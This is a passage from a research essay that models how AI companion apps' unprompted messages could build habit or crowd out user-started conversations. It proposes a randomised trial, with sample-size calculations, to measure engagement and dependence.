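Here b is the baseline, the number of conversations the user would start regardless of the previous week. Habit, h, is how many extra conversations the user starts for each conversation in the previous week. Crowding out, c, is how many user-started conversations each message from the system replaces. The system's response, m, is how many messages it sends for each conversation in the previous week.

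Suppose b is 7, h is 0.3, c is 0.16, m is 0.85 and r is 0.71, and the user had 10 conversations last week. The companion sends 8.5 messages and the user answers about 6. The user also starts 7 + 3 − 1.4 = 8.6 conversations, for a total of 14.7.

### When conversations level off

Adding the answered messages to the user-started conversations gives

next x = b + [h + m(r − c)] × x

The expression in square brackets decides whether there is a runaway loop. Each conversation leads to h more through habit. It also leads to m messages, each of which adds r conversations and removes c. If the total is below 1, the weekly increases shrink and conversations settle at

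x = b / [1 − h − m(r − c)]

If it is 1 or more, conversations keep increasing every week. (The result also assumes that c × m is below 1, which rules out ever-larger swings up and down. It then holds even if crowding out takes effect a week late.)

A value above 1 means that conversations increase until something outside the model stops them, such as a cap on messages or the user's patience. If the system sends a fixed number of messages a week, its side of the loop disappears, and conversations level off whenever h is below 1.

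Some apps don't follow the rule that more activity brings more messages. According to *A Life of Its Own* (2026), the companion app Miru may say a casual hello when a user has been quiet for a long time or hasn't replied to its last message. Quieter users then get more messages, so m is in effect negative. Total conversations settle more easily, but the share started by the companion rises as the user becomes less active. Another companion, N.E.K.O, is closer to the model because it waits longer before its next invitation to play a game if the user declines one.

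### When users start more conversations themselves

Without messages, user-started conversations settle at b/(1 − h). With messages, they settle at (1 − r × m) times the total. Comparing the two shows that users end up starting more conversations than they would have without messages exactly when

h × r > c

Each message brings r conversations, and each of those leads the user to start h more the following week. The message also replaces c conversations that the user would have started. User-started conversations therefore rise if rh is greater than c and fall if it is less. The system's response, m, affects the size of this change but not its direction. The same condition applies when messages are sent on a fixed schedule.

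The ComPeer trial gives rough values for every parameter except habit. Students answered 11.92 of 16.83 messages on average, so r is about 0.71. They started 2.75 fewer conversations than the control group, or 0.16 fewer per message received. The chatbot sent 0.85 messages per conversation. The model assumes that it sends more messages to students who talk more, but Liu and colleagues don't report whether it did.

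The table shows two users who each start 10 conversations a week before the messages begin. One has no habit effect (h = 0, b = 10). The other has an assumed habit effect of h = 0.3, with b set to 7 so that both begin at the same level.

| Week of messages | User-started, no habit | Total, no habit | User-started, with habit | Total, with habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
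| 1 | 8.6 | 14.7 | 8.6 | 14.7 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 16.9 | 9.4 | 18.3 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 18.4 | 10.4 | 23.1 |
| 8 | 7.5 | 18.8 | 11.4 | 27.7 |
| Eventually | 7.4 | 18.8 | 11.9 | 30.1 |

In the first week the two users behave identically, and both start fewer conversations than before. A one-week trial like ComPeer's would show crowding out in both cases but end before one user begins opening the app more than ever.

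The companion's initiative share is also 0.60 for both, because it equals r × m and doesn't depend on habit or crowding out. With unanswered messages included, the companion sends 68% of all openings in both cases. So even in a model this simple, we can't tell from the share whether a user is becoming more attached.

These results are very sensitive to c. The ComPeer difference is so uncertain that c could be anywhere from about 0.39 to slightly below zero. Users start more conversations only if habit exceeds about 0.23 when c is 0.16, or 0.55 when c is 0.39.

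### How strong the habit might be

The best benchmark for h comes from a social media experiment. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) paid a randomly chosen quarter of about 2,000 American adults to cut their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers for three weeks. The payments reduced use by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments ended, this group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than people who had not been paid, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less.

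The model produces an average gap of 19 minutes over the first three weeks when h is about 0.55. With that value, it predicts a gap of only about 3 minutes over the next three weeks, so real habits faded more slowly than the model allows. Allcott and colleagues' model represents this slower fading better because it includes a stock of past use that declines gradually, whereas the model here carries over only the previous week.

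If h is 0.55, the ComPeer values give h + m(r − c) = 1.02, and conversations would never level off. I include this calculation to show why h is worth measuring, rather than to forecast what will happen.

 Social media is a different product, and students who answered 71% of 17 messages a week would hardly answer 71% of 100.

Studies of companion users can't supply the number either. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot platform Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to do so at the end (a standardised coefficient of 0.43), which the researchers describe as engagement reinforcing itself. But a weekly habit effect of 0.3 would shrink to almost nothing over 52 weeks, and even one of 0.9 would shrink to 0.4%. In the model, continuity over a whole year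 has to come from differences in b, meaning that some people want to use companions more than others do.

### The experiment

Random assignment can separate habit from such differences, which no usage log could do for Pólya's urn. The trial would recruit people who already use a companion that only replies, and would not require them to talk to it. It would have three phases:

1. For two weeks, researchers log how many conversations each person starts.
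2. For eight weeks, they randomly assign each person to one of three groups. One group gets no messages. Another gets 16 a week at fixed times, whatever the user does. In the third, the number of messages follows the user's activity, at 0.85 for each conversation of the previous week, with a cap of five a day.
3. For six weeks, all messages stop and the logging continues.

That adds up to 16 weeks, somewhat longer than the three months that Liu and colleagues suggest for a follow-up to their own trial. The model predicts these numbers of user-started conversations:

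| | No messages | Fixed schedule | Follows activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No habit, eighth week of messages | 10 | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| No habit, first week after they stop | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Habit of 0.3, eighth week of messages | 10 | 11.2 | 11.4 |
| Habit of 0.3, first week after they stop | 10 | 13.8 | 15.3 |

The week after the messages stop is the most informative because, in the model, crowding out ends at once while habit carries over. If people who had received messages start more conversations that week than people who never got them, the messages have probably built a habit. If they start fewer, the messages may have weakened an existing routine, a lasting kind of crowding out that the model does not include.

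Comparing the fixed schedule with the one that follows activity tests the system's part of the loop. Without habit, both groups end up with about 16 messages and 19 conversations a week. With a habit of 0.3, the fixed schedule leads to about 23 conversations in the eighth week, and the schedule that follows activity leads to about 28.

Conversations could also rise just after the messages stop because users open the app to see why the companion has gone quiet, so the last phase needs to run for several weeks. With a habit of 0.3, the gap between the activity group and the group without messages would fall from 5.3 conversations in the first week to 1.6 in the second and 0.5 in the third. A longer-lasting gap would suggest a more durable habit, as in the social media experiment.

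Researchers could also estimate crowding out message by message. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) reviews designs that repeatedly randomise whether each person receives a message, as Bell and colleagues did with the drinking app. The software could skip a random fifth of the scheduled messages, and researchers could count how many conversations users started on those days. But skipping messages makes them less predictable, which might change how much users look forward to them. It would therefore be safer to skip messages for only part of the fixed-schedule group.

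### Measuring dependence and contact with people

Counting the conversations users start is not enough to measure dependence. Someone who waits for the companion's message might start no conversations after the messages stop and still feel the loss badly. Researchers would need to ask about losing access and about sadness when conversations end, both before and after the messages stop. They should also ask people directly whether they feel dependent, since *Always Want to Use it for Everything* found that existing scales did not closely match what participants said about themselves.

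Allcott and colleagues used two behavioural measures that would suit a study of companions. First, they asked people to choose between keeping a feature and receiving various sums of money, and carried out some of the choices. A similar offer could show how much someone would need to be paid to give up a companion for a week, though a high price might only mean that the person enjoys it. The second measure was whether people restricted their own use. Of those given an app for setting daily time limits, 78% set limits that constrained them and kept doing so, without being paid to. Allcott and colleagues define addiction as habit combined with trouble controlling use, so a user with a strong habit and no wish to cut down would not count as addicted.

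The most relevant measure of contact with people is how often users start conversations with friends and family. Researchers could get that count from donated WhatsApp records. They could also give every participant a chance to message an old friend, as Aknin and Sandstrom did, and record who does.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked 36 services with a browser extension. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations and in-person contact rose by 0.18 in the 14-day group relative to the one-day group. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the effects could differ for companion users. Stopping a companion from messaging first is also a much smaller change than blocking the whole system.

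Two weeks after the block ended, the 14-day group reported using AI less than the one-day group. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use did not differ significantly. The companion trial should therefore count conversations from logs rather than self-reports.

### How many people it would take

The ComPeer trial found a gap of 2.75 user-started conversations, with a spread (standard deviation) of about 4.6 within each group. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

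n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (4.6 / 2.75)² ≈ 44 people

If a fifth of participants dropped out, as in Zhao and colleagues' trial, researchers would have to recruit 55 per group, or 165 in all. That is probably too few, because some people use companions far more than others, and doubling the spread would quadruple the number needed. If the habit were weaker, with an h of 0.1, the gap after the messages stopped would be only about 1.1 conversations, and detecting it would take about 285 people per group.

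Dependence may need far larger groups, because the effects in earlier trials were small compared with the differences between people:

| Effect, in standard deviations | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.60 (the ComPeer gap in user-started conversations) | 44 |
| 0.30 (the effect Zhao and colleagues planned for) | 175 |
| 0.18 (their effect on in-person contact) | 485 |
| 0.10 (their effect on loneliness) | 1,570 |

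Measuring everyone at the start and adjusting for that score would roughly halve the number of participants needed, if scores at the start and end correlate at 0.7. Repeated surveys also helped Zhao and colleagues detect small effects. The effect here could still be hard to detect. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a chatbot designed to seek a relationship raised reliance by only 2.7 points out of 100 compared with a cold one, and changing who writes first could easily have a smaller effect.

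Recruiting so many people through an app is difficult. Bell and colleagues wanted 2,000 users but randomised only 598, partly because 40% did not consent. A companion company could reach enough people more easily, but it would have a stake in the result.

An average can also hide large effects on some people. In their later summary, *Digital addiction* (2026), Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants in the social media experiment and more than an hour for 32%. Recruiting additional heavy users would make effects on them easier to detect. These users might also find it hardest when the messages stop, so the researchers would need to monitor them and let anyone turn the messages back on. Participants who did so would stay in their original group for the analysis, and the number who did would be a separate measure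 of dependence.
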